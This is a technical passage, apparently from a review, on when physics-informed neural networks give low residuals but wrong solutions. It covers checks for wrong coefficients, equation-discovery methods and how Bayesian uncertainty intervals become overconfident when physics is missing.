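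"Worse" here means that a network violated the identity. Musah does not report the solution error of either network in these pairs, so the results do not show that the network with the lower residual was further from the true solution. A network that satisfies the identity but has 34 times the other's residual could also be badly wrong. In the disk problem, even the built-in network's residual was about 46,000 times that of the reference solution.

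Including the penalty in the comparison can also remove the inversion. In the disk problem, the weakly penalised network's total loss was 0.00601 + 0.001 × 3.3, or about 0.0093, which is higher than the built-in network's 0.0061. Ranking these two by total loss would have picked the built-in network, which satisfies the identity. Musah did not rank the other pairs by total loss.

The study has a single author and covers only small problems. Its 95% interval for the overall rate (72–90%) treats the pairs as independent, although they come from only two equations. The paper breaks the 53 inversions down by network design, but those counts add up to 43. It also justifies its choice of interval by saying that one problem had a rate of 100%, when the reported rates are 72% and 94%. These discrepancies suggest that the text may mix results from different sets of runs. The finding that a large majority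 of pairs were inversions is still hard to dismiss, but the exact rates need replication.

### How a weak penalty buys a lower residual

The steady rod is a simple example of this trade. Suppose the network returns the temperature u and its slope q separately, so that the equation becomes −q′ = 1 and the identity is q = u′. Because the temperature no longer appears in the equation, the network can return the exact slope, q = 1/2 − x, with a temperature of zero everywhere, which is wrong. This output has zero equation residual and meets the boundary conditions, but it violates the identity.

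This output violates only the identity. The mean squared violation is 1/12, but a weight of 0.001 reduces its contribution to the loss to 0.00008. The built-in network that was 2% too high everywhere has a loss of 0.0004. In this case, even the total loss is lower for a 100% error than for a 2% error.

Musah explains the general effect as a relaxation, which means that removing a restriction can only lower the best achievable score:

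lowest residual with the identity free ≤ lowest residual with the identity enforced

The penalised version allows every network that satisfies the identity, and many that do not. A lower weight penalises violations less. This agrees with the disk problem, where raising the weight from 0.001 to 1 reduced the violation by a factor of more than 400 but made the residual about 19 times larger.

The inequality does not specify how much the penalised version gains. The true solution satisfies both the equation and the identity, so with a large enough network and perfect training, both sides approach zero and the advantage disappears. The inversions therefore depend on limited network size and imperfect training. Musah partly recognises this, noting that neither version reaches its global minimum.

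The two versions also differ in the order of the derivatives they need. In the disk problem, building in the identity puts fourth derivatives of ψ into the equation, whereas the penalised version needs only second derivatives. For Burgers' equation, the built-in version needs second derivatives and the penalised version only first. Higher derivatives tend to make training harder, so part of the gap in residuals may come from this rather than from a trade-off between the residual and the identity. Musah's experiments cannot separate the two causes.

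### An acceptance test, and a pattern that passes it

Musah's remedy is to compare residuals only between networks that have passed four other checks. For the disk, the program evaluates each network at 6,000 interior points and 1,024 points on the rim, none of them used in training. It then applies these requirements in order:

1. The mean squared violation of the identity is at most 0.000001.
2. The mean squared streamfunction on the rim, where it should be zero, is at most 0.000001.
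3. A "solvability" integral is close to zero.
4. The enstrophy, a measure of the total amount of spin, is at least 0.0001, which rules out a fluid at rest.

The network with the lowest equation residual wins among those that remain.

The third check integrates **u**·∇ω over the disk. The flow moves vorticity around inside the disk but carries none across the rim, so the gains and losses must cancel. Musah divides the average of **u**·∇ω by the average of its absolute value and allows a ratio of up to 0.05. The calculation takes little computation and needs no reference solution.

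In the disk problem, though, this check adds almost nothing. The integral is zero for any vorticity field if the streamfunction vanishes on the rim, and Musah built that condition into every network. The check was more useful on the other problems, where it rejected the penalised network in 38 of the 64 pairs and in all 48 architecture pairs. Musah writes that the check never rejected a network with the identity built in, but elsewhere attributes the two architecture pairs that did not invert to such rejections.

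Musah found a more serious gap in the test by adding a template to the network. The template pulled the vorticity towards four chosen positions, as a modeller might do to encourage an expected pattern. The resulting network passed every check, with an enstrophy of 0.601. Musah then deleted the source that drives the flow and trained the same design again. Without the source, there was no physical reason for four vortices to appear, but the new network also passed every check, with an enstrophy of 0.569.

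By these figures, 95% of the enstrophy remained without its supposed cause. The abstract gives 97%, and a later section gives the second enstrophy as 0.249, which would make the share 41%. The exact share is uncertain, but all three figures support the main point that a template can supply much of a pattern that a reader would credit to the physics.

Both enstrophies are also less than 4% of the reference value, 15.7. The fourth check misses this because its threshold is so low. Musah suggests setting the threshold relative to a reference solution, which is possible only when one is available. The disk benchmark has a further problem because the printed equations fix the streamfunction on the rim but not the vorticity. Adding a uniform rotation to a symmetric solution gives another exact solution with a different enstrophy. A network could therefore satisfy the identity, the boundary condition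 and the equation perfectly and still differ from the reference, whose solver also sets the vorticity to zero outside the disk.

Residuals do not reveal the problem with the template. The network trained without the source had a residual of 0.00635, against 0.0868 for the one trained with it. The lower residual was almost certainly computed from the equation without the source, because the source alone has a mean square of about 0.18 and a network trained without it would be unlikely to cancel it. If so, the two residuals measure error in different equations and should not be ranked against each other.

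Musah recommends deleting the source term as a routine test for any PINN with a built-in pattern. If the pattern remains, its presence is not evidence that the equation produced it, although the pattern may still be correct. The test can only remove terms that are in the equation, so it cannot reveal a process that the modeller left out.

### Accurate values with inaccurate derivatives

A network can match a function closely while getting its derivatives wrong. In *A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks*, Koyamada (2026) measured this for sin(x) between −2π and 2π and exp(x) between −2 and 2. Koyamada trained networks with three hidden layers of 64 units on function values alone, then used automatic differentiation to compare their second derivatives with the exact ones. The table gives root-mean-square errors and the largest error in the second derivative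 for two smooth activation functions.

| Function | Activation | Error in the value | Error in the second derivative | Largest error in the second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | Sine | 0.0021 | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| exp(x) | Sine | 0.0045 | 0.58 | 3.9 |
| exp(x) | Hyperbolic tangent | 0.0128 | 0.83 | 6.2 |

The second derivative of exp(x) is also exp(x), which reaches 7.4 at the right-hand end, where the errors were largest. An error of 6.2 there is most of the correct value, yet the fitted curve looked accurate in a plot. Increasing the number of training points from 32 to 512 did not reliably help.

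Koyamada suggests that such errors could make a PINN's residual unreliable. The experiment does not test this, because the training did not use an equation. In a PINN, a wrong second derivative at a collocation point would normally raise the residual there, and training would tend to correct it. The experiment does show that an output can have accurate values and a large residual, as with the rippled rod. Selecting by residual could then reject a good solution.

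Averaging the values can also hide errors. In *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation*, Koyamada and Ohtani compared a standard PINN with one that adds a neural network to a sum of Trefftz functions, which satisfy the equation exactly. They trained both on samples of an exact magnetic field with the twisted shape used in some fusion reactors. In the exact field, each field line stays on one of a set of nested surfaces. The Trefftz version's field lines also stayed on these surfaces, but the standard PINN's crossed them. A second test covered a single time step of the Taylor–Green vortex, a regular pattern of decaying eddies. The standard PINN shifted and distorted the streamlines, while the Trefftz version kept their symmetry.

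Koyamada's later paper describes this as a comparison of solutions with similarly small residuals. But the original study matched the models on their mean squared error against the exact solution, so it shows that two networks with similar average errors can differ in a feature that matters to the user, not that equal residuals can give different flows. The comparison is also only visual, with no numerical measure of how far the lines strayed. The magnetic test favoured the Trefftz version because that version was built from functions that solve the same equation as the exact field.

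Tracing a field line means integrating the field's direction over a long distance, so small errors that point the same way accumulate. An error of 0.1% of the field strength that always points outwards adds only one millionth to the relative mean squared error, but it moves the line 1 mm for every metre, or 10 cm after 100 metres.

*Physics-informed structural diagnostics of model–data agreement beyond scalar metrics* (Haddadi, Kloskowski and Mironowicz, 2026) proposes a way to separate such systematic errors from scatter when a physical law can be written as a straight line. Suppose the true law is y = x, with measurements between −1 and 1. A model with the right slope but random errors of 0.2 has a root-mean-square error of 0.2. A model with a slope of 0.8 and no scatter has a lower error, 0.115, but at x = 5 it is off by 1, while the first model is still typically off by 0.2.

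Haddadi and colleagues' method fits one straight line to the predictions and measurements together, then fits a separate line to each. If the shared line fits much worse, the model and the data follow different relationships. A second number measures how much the scatter grows when the predictions and measurements are combined. They applied the method to 763 chemical systems and two types of machine-learning model, with 40 trained versions of each. Averaging the 40 versions reduced the scatter but left the mismatch between the lines almost unchanged. In a typical system, forcing a shared line still raised the total squared misfit more than tenfold. The models were not PINNs, and the method requires measurements, but the result is a warning that a better average score can come from reducing scatter without correcting the physics.

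### Would hard constraints or fuller training help?

One reply to Musah is to build in every identity the modeller knows, so that training cannot violate one to reach a lower residual. *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026) argues for doing this with boundary conditions, on the grounds that adjusting the penalty weights reduces the problems of penalties but does not remove them. Building in an identity isn't always the best choice, however. *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) recommends trying hard constraints first but warns that they can slow or impair training and are difficult to apply to the PDE itself in an ordinary PINN.

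*A Systematic Analysis of Automatic Differentiation versus Discretization-based Constraints* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it compares the networks' predictions with exact or high-resolution solutions. Hard boundary conditions improved accuracy by several orders of magnitude under the same training settings, but they did not make the loss a reliable guide to accuracy. In the lid-driven cavity, with every boundary condition built in, a standard PINN did well up to a Reynolds number of 300. Although the loss converged normally throughout, the error rose sharply at 400, and at higher values the predictions lost the essential features of the flow.

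They also tested air flowing past a cylinder at eight times the speed of sound, where only some of the boundary conditions could be built in. An ordinary network and a graph network, which passes information between neighbouring grid points, used the same approximation of the equations on the same grid. After 50,000 training steps, the ordinary network had much lower residuals for both the equations and the boundary conditions. But it had smoothed away the structure behind the shock wave, and its prediction had worsened as its loss fell. The graph network's flow was closer to the conventional solution, although its shock was also blurred. The network with the lower residuals therefore gave the worse solution, and there was no separate identity to explain this.

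These tests show that simply training for longer can make a solution worse while its score improves, but they leave open whether better training would help. Guo and colleagues used single precision, a fixed set of points and the Adam optimiser, and the earlier work on precision and overfitting gives reasons to doubt that combination. They did not repeat the failed runs in double precision or report residuals at fresh points.

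Even with hard constraints and perfect training, a low loss does not guarantee an accurate solution. Park, Song and Kang (2024), in *Beyond Derivative Pathology of PINNs*, constructed an equation on a disk whose only solution is zero, and a sequence of functions that equal 1 except in a rim where they fall to zero. As the rim gets thinner, the loss approaches zero, even though the functions approach 1 almost everywhere. This happens because a coefficient in the equation vanishes at the edge, so the steep slope there adds little to the loss. Soft boundary conditions and gaps between collocation points cannot be responsible, because every function is zero on the boundary and the loss covers the whole disk. The equation is artificial, and the same construction would not work for one whose coefficients stay away from zero.

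Park and colleagues' remedy is the kind of penalised identity that Musah warns about. Their network outputs the solution and its gradient separately, and the loss penalises any difference between that gradient and the derivatives of the output solution. They proved that for second-order linear equations, under some technical conditions, the output converges to a solution if every term of the loss goes to zero and the separate gradient also converges. This is compatible with Musah's results because the proof requires the identity's violation to vanish along with the residual, whereas Musah's penalised networks had a small residual and a large violation. Anyone who uses such a penalty should therefore report the identity's unweighted violation next to the equation residual, and measure both at points not used in training.

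## Whether wrong physics can be detected from the trained network alone

Suppose an engineer receives a trained PINN and a file listing its equation and coefficients, but has no measurements and no independent solution. The engineer can evaluate the network anywhere, differentiate its output and substitute the result into any equation. This is often enough to work out which coefficient the network was trained with. If it differs from the one in the file, someone has made a mistake, such as loading an old configuration or mixing up units. But the engineer cannot learn from the network whether the coefficient in the file is right for the real system, or whether the equation is complete.

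### Six checks that failed

*Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* reports that none of six methods for detecting a wrong coefficient worked reliably when tested on the lid-driven cavity.

Two of the checks need a correct network for comparison. One substitutes the suspect network into the documented equation and measures the residual. For a network trained at a Reynolds number (Re) of 150 but documented as 100, the residual was 0.0112, against 0.0034 for a correct network. Someone with only the suspect network cannot tell that 0.0112 is high, and at higher Reynolds numbers the variation between training runs obscured the difference. The other check compares training losses. The wrong network's loss was 2.7 times the correct one's at Re = 100, but lower than the correct one's at Re = 400. Even at Re = 100, about 38% of correct networks had a loss above 0.01, the paper's threshold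 for suspicion.

Two more checks train several networks and compare their predictions. The first trains three networks with the same wrong coefficient. They should agree if training goes well, so agreement would not show that the coefficient is right. In practice, their predictions varied by 0.470, far more than the 0.175 by which they differed from those of a correct network. The second check trains networks with coefficients 2%, 5% and 10% above and below the documented value, to see whether the suspect network stands out. It did not, because its distance from the group was only 0.44 to 0.81 times the spread within the group.

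A fifth check tests whether the fluid entering each small region equals the fluid leaving it. This condition does not involve viscosity, so the correct flow at any Reynolds number satisfies it. The wrong networks violated it more than the correct ones at Re = 100 and 150, and less at Re = 400 and 800.

The last check freezes the network's weights and uses gradient descent to adjust only the Reynolds number. The answer depended on the starting value. Because the weights were frozen, the paper's explanation that the network absorbs the information through them cannot apply here. In their October follow-up, McShannon and Dietrich point out that the minimised quantity has an exact minimum that can be calculated directly. The information was therefore present, and the optimiser failed to reach the minimum. A likely reason is that the equation contains 1/Re, which changes by only about 0.0001 when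 Re goes from 100 to 101, so the slope is very shallow.

Most of these figures come from between one and three networks per case, so the exact ratios mean little.

### Sweeping the coefficient

The June paper's solution is to replace gradient descent with a simple search. The engineer freezes the network, recomputes the residual for a range of coefficients, and finds where it is smallest. A network that nearly solves the equation for Re = 150 has a small residual at that value and a larger one at others. Only the position of the minimum matters, so the engineer does not need a correct network for comparison.

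*Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* applied the sweep to six cavity networks, using 31 Reynolds numbers. For the three networks trained at Re = 100, the minimum fell between 100 and 105. For the three trained at Re = 150 but documented as Re = 100, it fell between 145 and 155. The two flows differed in average kinetic energy by only about 1%, so checking that average would have missed the error. The sweep also found the training value for Burgers' equation with doubled viscosity and for convection-diffusion with tripled diffusivity.

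The same method would catch the earlier mistake with the rod, where someone entered a diffusivity of 0.05 instead of 0.1. That network's residual is zero only at 0.05, so comparing this value with the file would reveal the error if the file lists 0.1.

### A formula for the minimum

The search is unnecessary when the residual is linear in the coefficient. McShannon and Dietrich write the residual at each point as A − νB, where ν is the coefficient, B is the term it multiplies, and A is everything else. For the rod, A is the rate of change of temperature and B is the curvature. For the cavity, ν is 1/Re and B is the viscous term.

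Treat A and B as lists with one entry per point, and let AᵀB stand for the sum of the products of their entries. The sum of the squared residuals is then

AᵀA − 2ν AᵀB + ν² BᵀB

This is a parabola in ν. Its slope, −2AᵀB + 2ν BᵀB, is zero at

ν̂ = AᵀB / BᵀB

This is the value at the bottom of the sweep. Calculating it takes about as much work as computing the loss once. It gave Reynolds numbers of 99 to 103 for the correct cavity networks and 149 to 152 for the wrong ones.

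A second number measures how well the network satisfies its equation at that value:

ρ = ‖A − ν̂B‖² / ‖A‖²

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. This normalized residual, ρ, is the share of A that no multiple of B can explain. It is 0 if the network satisfies the equation exactly for some coefficient, and 1 if B explains nothing. Dividing by the size of A removes the units and corrects for the way a small coefficient can lower the raw loss. In the cavity runs where the wrong networks had the lower loss for most of training, their ρ was higher at every stage, although the early differences were within the variation between seeds.

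### A worked example with an error bar

This example again uses the rod network that was trained with a diffusivity of 0.05 but documented as using 0.1, and now assumes that training was slightly imperfect. The table gives made-up values at one point in each of four regions, on a temperature scale where the initial peak is 1.

| Region | A (rate of change) | B (curvature) | A × B | B² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
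| 1 | −0.41 | −8 | 3.28 | 64 |
| 2 | −0.29 | −6 | 1.74 | 36 |
| 3 | −0.21 | −4 | 0.84 | 16 |
| 4 | −0.09 | −2 | 0.18 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 6.04 | 120 |

The estimate is 6.04/120, or 0.0503, and ρ is 0.0013. The engineer needs to know how uncertain the estimate is to decide whether a documented value is too far from 0.0503.

The block bootstrap measures this by repeating the calculation on random selections of four regions, where the same region can appear more than once. Regions 1, 1, 3 and 4 give 7.58/148, or 0.0512. Regions 2, 2, 3 and 4 give 4.50/92, or 0.0489. Over all possible selections, the standard deviation of this ratio is 0.0010.

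The decision rule flags a network if its estimate differs from the documented value by more than 2.576 standard deviations, which would happen by chance 1% of the time if the errors followed a bell curve. The documented value of 0.1 is 49 standard deviations from the estimate, so the rule flags this network. The rule would not flag the network for any documented value between 0.0477 and 0.0530, so with only four points it could miss an error of 5%.

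McShannon and Dietrich divided 10,000 points into 64 regions and randomly resampled whole regions 400 times, a method called the block bootstrap. They resampled regions because a PINN's residuals are concentrated near features such as shocks and corners, so neighbouring points are not independent. On Burgers' equation, the block bootstrap estimated the scatter between seeds to within a factor of two, while the standard formula, which treats the points as independent, understated it by a factor of 7 to 29.

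The error bar and ρ both have a blind spot. Suppose the rod network's residual at its training value of 0.05 happened to be exactly 0.01 times the curvature. Then A would equal 0.06B, the estimate would be 0.06, and both ρ and the bootstrap error would be zero. More generally,

relative error in ν̂ ≈ √ρ × |cot θ|

where θ is the angle between B and the residual at the training value. If the residual has nearly the same pattern as B, the cotangent is large and a small ρ can accompany a large error. The engineer can't calculate θ without already knowing the training value, so the link between ρ and accuracy has to come from experiments. Across 36 convection-diffusion networks, the correlation between the two was 0.72 on logarithmic scales.

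### Calibration on Burgers' equation

To see how often the rule is wrong, McShannon and Dietrich trained 300 networks on Burgers' equation with the correct viscosity, and groups of six with slightly wrong viscosities. They applied the rule after 20,000 steps of Adam, which they call the practical budget, and again to some of the networks after further training with L-BFGS.

| Error in the viscosity | Flagged at the practical budget | Flagged after L-BFGS |
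|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 300 | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5% | – | 1 of 6 |
| 1% | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 1.5% | – | 6 of 6 |
| 2% | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 3% | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| 5% | 6 of 6 | – |

The rule uses only the trained network and takes almost no computation. At the practical budget, it caught every error of 2% or more, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The raw loss could not do this even when the viscosity was three times too large. After L-BFGS training, the rule caught two thirds of the 1% errors but missed one of the twelve 2% errors.

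The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection of large errors. Three false alarms in 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 3%, and none in 30 is compatible with a rate of 10%. At the practical budget, the estimates for correct networks varied about twice as much as expected from the typical bootstrap error, and one was off by 3.9%. The largest errors occurred in networks with the largest ρ, so a high ρ is a reason to train further before trusting the estimate. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when mistakes are rare. If one model in a hundred had a 2% error, about half the flags would be false.

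These figures apply only to Burgers' equation with this type of network and training. In the cavity, the lid's speed jumps to zero at the corners, which a smooth network cannot reproduce, and the estimates were off by 11.9%. Smoothing the lid's speed near the corners reduced this to 0.085%. The estimates were also stable when the calculation left out a strip along the walls between 1% and 5% of the cavity's width. With no strip left out, the estimated Reynolds numbers ranged from 413 to 738, although the true values were 400 and 600. Applying the rule to a new problem therefore requires calibrating it again by training many networks with known coefficients.

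The formula also requires the residual to be linear in the coefficient. It would not work for an unknown exponent, for example, although the engineer could still do a sweep.

### Errors that pass the audit

The audit compares the network with its documentation, so it finds nothing wrong if both contain the same error. For example, if the leaking rod is documented as having a diffusivity of 0.01 and no leak, the audit estimates the diffusivity as 0.01 and ρ is zero.

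A network can also encode the documented coefficient and still solve its equation badly. McShannon and Dietrich found that cavity networks trained on the correct physics at Re = 400 differed from a benchmark simulation by 10% to 63%, depending on the velocity component and the training, even though their coefficients clearly distinguished them from networks trained on the wrong physics.

Their test on singularities shows that a network's design can partly hide an error in the equation. They used the CCF equations, where the rate λ of the singularity appears both in the equation and in the network's design, which fixes how the solution decays at large distances. When only the equation had the wrong λ, the estimate moved by just 45% of the error, because the design kept the network close to the correct rate. ρ was more sensitive. An error of 0.2% raised it to eight times its typical value,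 above the highest value from 30 correct networks.

When the equation and the design used the same wrong rate, the estimate matched that rate to within 0.11%, but ρ stayed within the range seen in correct networks for errors of up to 2%. If the documentation gives the same rate, the audit finds nothing wrong. Yet smooth solutions appear to exist only at isolated values of λ, so these networks were probably approximating solutions that do not exist. Retraining at nearby rates, as Wang, Bennani and colleagues did, might expose the error, but McShannon and Dietrich did not test this at the much higher accuracy it requires.

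In an inverse problem, training chooses the coefficient, and a sweep will tend to confirm that value even if it is wrong. In *Beyond Field Accuracy*, Zhang and Tao (2026) trained 240 networks on three equations to infer a coefficient from 200 very noisy readings. The coefficients were off by 11.4% on average. A conventional solver fitted to the same readings was off by 9.0%, so noise probably accounts for much of the error. They then froze each network and estimated which coefficient would give the smallest residual. This estimate was on the same side of the true coefficient as the trained value in 237 of the 240 runs, and the errors of the two differed by only about one percentage point on average. A sweep would therefore usually have confirmed the wrong answer. The estimate is calculated from the true coefficient, so it can explain errors in test problems but can't detect them in practice,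 as Zhang and Tao acknowledge.

### Processes that nobody listed

An engineer who suspects a leak could add it to the audit. The formula extends to several coefficients, and McShannon and Dietrich used it to recover a drift speed to within 0.03% and a diffusivity to within 0.08% from the same networks. For the rod, the residual would become

∂u/∂t − D ∂²u/∂x² + k u

and the calculation would estimate D and k together. If the rod starts with a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, it gives k = 0. This is correct, because the network solves an equation without a leak, but it reveals nothing about the rod. If the rod starts with a single hump, the calculation has no definite answer, because the two terms are again indistinguishable.

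Adding more candidate terms does not help detect wrong physics. A well-trained network satisfies the equation its makers chose, so the calculation either gives every other term a coefficient of zero or has no unique answer. Musah's test of deleting the source term has the same limitation. Finding a process that nobody listed requires information from the real system.

An engineer who has measurements can look for patterns in the mismatches between them and the model's predictions. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) describes a test that uses 13 smooth patterns, such as waves and curves, each at 12 positive and negative sizes. For each of the 156 combinations, the program calculates how much more likely the mismatches are if the pattern is present than if they are pure noise. It averages the 156 ratios, updates the average with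 each new reading, and rejects the model if the average reaches 20. If the noise level is known and the readings were not used to fit the model, a correct model has at most a 5% chance of being rejected, however often the user checks the result.

On three problems, including the flow of an ice stream, wrong models passed the common check on the overall size of the mismatch, even though their predictions were materially off. The pattern test detected these models, often from a fraction of the readings. It can be used without naming the missing process, but that process must leave a pattern in the mismatch, and it leaves none in the single-hump rod with a fitted diffusivity.

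Fock found that a missing process can be harder to detect when it is larger. One of his tests compares two measures of how sharply the data determine the coefficient, which should agree if the equation is right. He applied it to heat flow with an omitted reaction term, using 30 simulated data sets for each strength of the reaction. The test detected the omission in 93% of them at a strength of 0.16, but in only 7% at 0.18. Detection rose to 37% at 0.20 and 100% at 0.23. Another test, which fits each quarter of the experiment separately, detected the omission in all 30 data sets at 0.18, so using both tests is safer.

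The test can flag a network because of incomplete training as well as missing physics. In one of Fock's experiments, it flagged 30 of 200 networks that had the correct equation, because training had not reached the minimum. To check for this, he refits the same equation to the data with an exact formula or a conventional solver. If the test no longer flags the fit, incomplete training was probably the cause.

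### Whether equation discovery closes the gap

Equation-discovery methods go further and try to find the equation from the data. The best known, SINDy, starts with a library of candidate terms, such as u, u² and the curvature. It calculates each term from the measurements, then looks for a small set of terms that together match the observed rate of change. McShannon and Dietrich's formula is the same calculation with a single known term. If the library includes a term for the leak and the data are good enough, SINDy can find the leak even if nobody specifically suspected it.

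Clean data are important for identifying the correct equation. In *FoundPDE*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested discovery methods on four reaction-diffusion equations with 20 starting states each. The library's seven terms included every true one. The table shows how many of the 80 cases each method identified correctly. Weak SINDy is a version of SINDy that avoids differentiating noisy data, and FoundPDE is a neural network trained on simulated examples from 20 families of equations.

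| Method | Clean data | 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| SINDy | 50 | At most 9 |
| Weak SINDy | 53 | At most 17 |
| FoundPDE | 68 | 54 |

With noise, SINDy typically dropped the diffusion term and added false reaction terms. FoundPDE was much more robust, but when Liu and colleagues added 5% noise to its input in a case of plain heat flow, it returned an equation with a false reaction term. An engineer using either method as a check could conclude that a perfectly insulated rod was losing heat.

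Despite its advantage, FoundPDE needs further training or extra steps to handle combinations of terms that were not in its training examples. SINDy can only use terms from its library. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows* (2026) observes that choosing the library shifts the modelling work from deriving an equation to deciding which terms it might contain.

A larger library is more likely to include the missing term, but it also includes more terms that resemble each other. Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026), in *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, tested SINDy on a simulation of two predators sharing one prey. The first predator's growth depended on its own population and on the product of its population and the prey's. SINDy returned four terms for this growth, all of them wrong and all involving the second predator. Across their tests,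 the false terms were strongly correlated with the true terms they replaced.

Programs can also build the library themselves. *AutoSINDy* (Basiri and Nicholson, 2026) searches over mathematical formulas to propose terms, removes near-duplicates, and passes the rest to weak SINDy. Automating this step makes it much less likely that a term is missing because nobody thought of it. In tests on six systems that change over time but not in space, with up to 20% noise, AutoSINDy succeeded in 89.7% of runs, against at most 45.0% for the other methods. Success meant predicting a new run accurately, which is a weaker requirement than finding the right terms, although AutoSINDy also found more of those than the other methods did.

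Another approach keeps the known equation and looks for missing terms only in the part of the measurements that the equation doesn't explain. *Discovering Unknown Inverter Governing Equations via Physics-Informed Sparse Machine Learning* (2026) fits a neural network to this part, much like the discrepancy terms described earlier, and then uses sparse regression to turn the network into a formula. The network smooths out noise, which makes the regression easier, but any error in the network carries over into the formula.

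The data may fit more than one equation. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (2022) gives the example of a soliton, a single wave that keeps its shape as it travels. It solves a complicated equation for water waves, but like any wave of fixed shape, it also solves the simple convection equation. No algorithm can tell from that one wave which equation is right. Diffusion is especially difficult because it quickly smooths out differences. *How much can one learn a partial differential equation from its solution?* (2022) shows that all the snapshots from a single diffusion experiment can be close to combinations of a few basic shapes, and the rod with one hump has only one such shape. A term can also be too small to detect. *What Should a Large Language Model See?* (2026) describes a case where u decays so fast that a u² term is negligible for most of the experiment, whether or not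 it belongs in the equation.

Experiments with different starting states help, as they did for the rod. But *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) notes that there was still no general theory of when several solutions are enough to identify an equation, and derives results for equations without spatial derivatives. Even with many experiments, a library built from the measured quantities may not contain the missing process. If the rod loses heat to a room whose changing temperature nobody records, no formula in the rod's own temperature describes the loss correctly. A leak term found through equation discovery is therefore a hypothesis, which an engineer could test by adding insulation and measuring the rod again.

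## Whether the stated uncertainty covers missing physics

A network that cannot reveal a missing process might be safe to use if its error bars were wide enough to allow for the omission. Several extensions of the basic PINN return an interval at each point as well as a value. Most assume that the encoded equation is correct, so missing physics does not widen the interval, which can become very narrow around a wrong answer. The main exception is conformal prediction, which sets the interval's width from the differences between predictions and measurements. The interval accounts for missing physics only if the measurements come from the real system, under conditions like those in which people will use the network.

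### What false confidence means

A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The share of intervals that do is called the coverage, and a method is well calibrated if its coverage matches the stated level, whether 50%, 90% or 95%. False confidence means that coverage is below the stated level. If a network gives 95% intervals for the temperature at 200 points on a rod and only 120 of them contain the true temperature, its coverage is 60% and it is overconfident.

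Coverage, like solution error, depends on the reference it is measured against. If the encoded equation leaves out some physics, a network's intervals can contain the equation's exact solution 95% of the time and never contain the real system's values.

A prediction for the rod can be wrong for four reasons. The thermometers may be noisy, or there may be too few of them to determine the temperature between them. Training may have stopped before the network solved its equation. Or the equation may lack a term, such as one for heat leaking out. Statisticians call uncertainty from noise aleatoric and uncertainty from limited knowledge epistemic. Doubt about the equation is epistemic, but a method that reports "epistemic uncertainty" includes this doubt only if someone built it in.

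### How a Bayesian PINN produces an interval

A Bayesian PINN, which Yang, Meng and Karniadakis introduced in 2021, assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, whereas ordinary training searches for one good set. It starts from a prior, the probability of each set before any evidence, which is usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. It then multiplies the prior by a likelihood, which measures how well the weights fit the evidence.

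The evidence consists of the thermometer readings and the equation. To include the equation, the program acts as if someone had measured the residual at every collocation point and found it to be zero, with a typical error of σ_r. If σ_d is the typical error of a thermometer, the result, called the posterior, is

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−Σ mismatch² / 2σ_d²) × exp(−Σ residual² / 2σ_r²)

The first sum runs over the readings and the second over the collocation points. The program draws many sets of weights from the posterior, calculates the temperature from each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these temperatures. Programs can't calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic network, so they approximate it, either by fitting a simpler distribution to it (variational inference) or by using a slower sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

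The spread of the weights represents limited data, and σ_d represents noise. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains that σ_d can be a constant chosen by the user or a value that the network learns and that varies from place to place. Only σ_r allows for error in the equation. *A Statistician's Overview of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2025) describes σ_r as the modeller's prior belief in how well the PDE represents the process. σ_r can account for minor discrepancies, but the standard Bayesian PINN has no explicit term for model error, even though real processes are usually more complicated than the PDE.

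A small σ_r, like a large multiplier on the interior term of the loss, makes any departure from the encoded equation very improbable, so the posterior concentrates on weights that give near-solutions. Adding collocation points has a similar effect, because each one acts as another imaginary measurement. The posterior can therefore narrow without any new real measurements.

### An interval that shrinks around a wrong answer

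Return to the leaking rod, whose true peak after two hours is 0.302. The heat equation without the leak gives 0.821. To keep the calculation short, suppose that the peak is the only unknown and that the prior favours no value. A thermometer with a standard deviation of 0.05 happens to give exactly the right reading, 0.302. The equation acts as a second measurement, of 0.821, with standard deviation *s*. Combining the two gives a bell curve with

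mean = (0.302/0.05² + 0.821/s²) / (1/0.05² + 1/s²)

standard deviation = 1 / √(1/0.05² + 1/s²)

| Assumed error of the equation, s | Estimated peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.210 to 0.405 |
| 0.05 | 0.562 | 0.492 to 0.631 |
| 0.005 | 0.816 | 0.806 to 0.826 |

Only the first interval contains the true peak. As *s* approaches zero, the interval shrinks to the single value 0.821. The formula for the standard deviation contains neither 0.302 nor 0.821, so a disagreement between the thermometer and the equation does not widen the interval. In the second row, the two differ by seven standard deviations, but the combined interval is narrower than the one either gives alone.

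More measurements can also narrow an interval around a wrong answer. If the engineer lets the program fit the diffusivity, the fitted value compensates for the leak and comes out near 0.0607 instead of 0.01. With 100 readings of the peak after two hours, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% interval for the diffusivity is 0.0600 to 0.0613. With 10,000 readings, it is ten times narrower. If the engineer used the first interval to predict the peak for the rod that starts with a hump and a dip, the predicted range would be 0.0079 to 0.0088, but the true value is 0.167.

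This behaviour is general. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that, under certain conditions, a posterior built on a wrong model concentrates on the version of that model closest to the truth as data accumulate. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that the coverage of the resulting intervals can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

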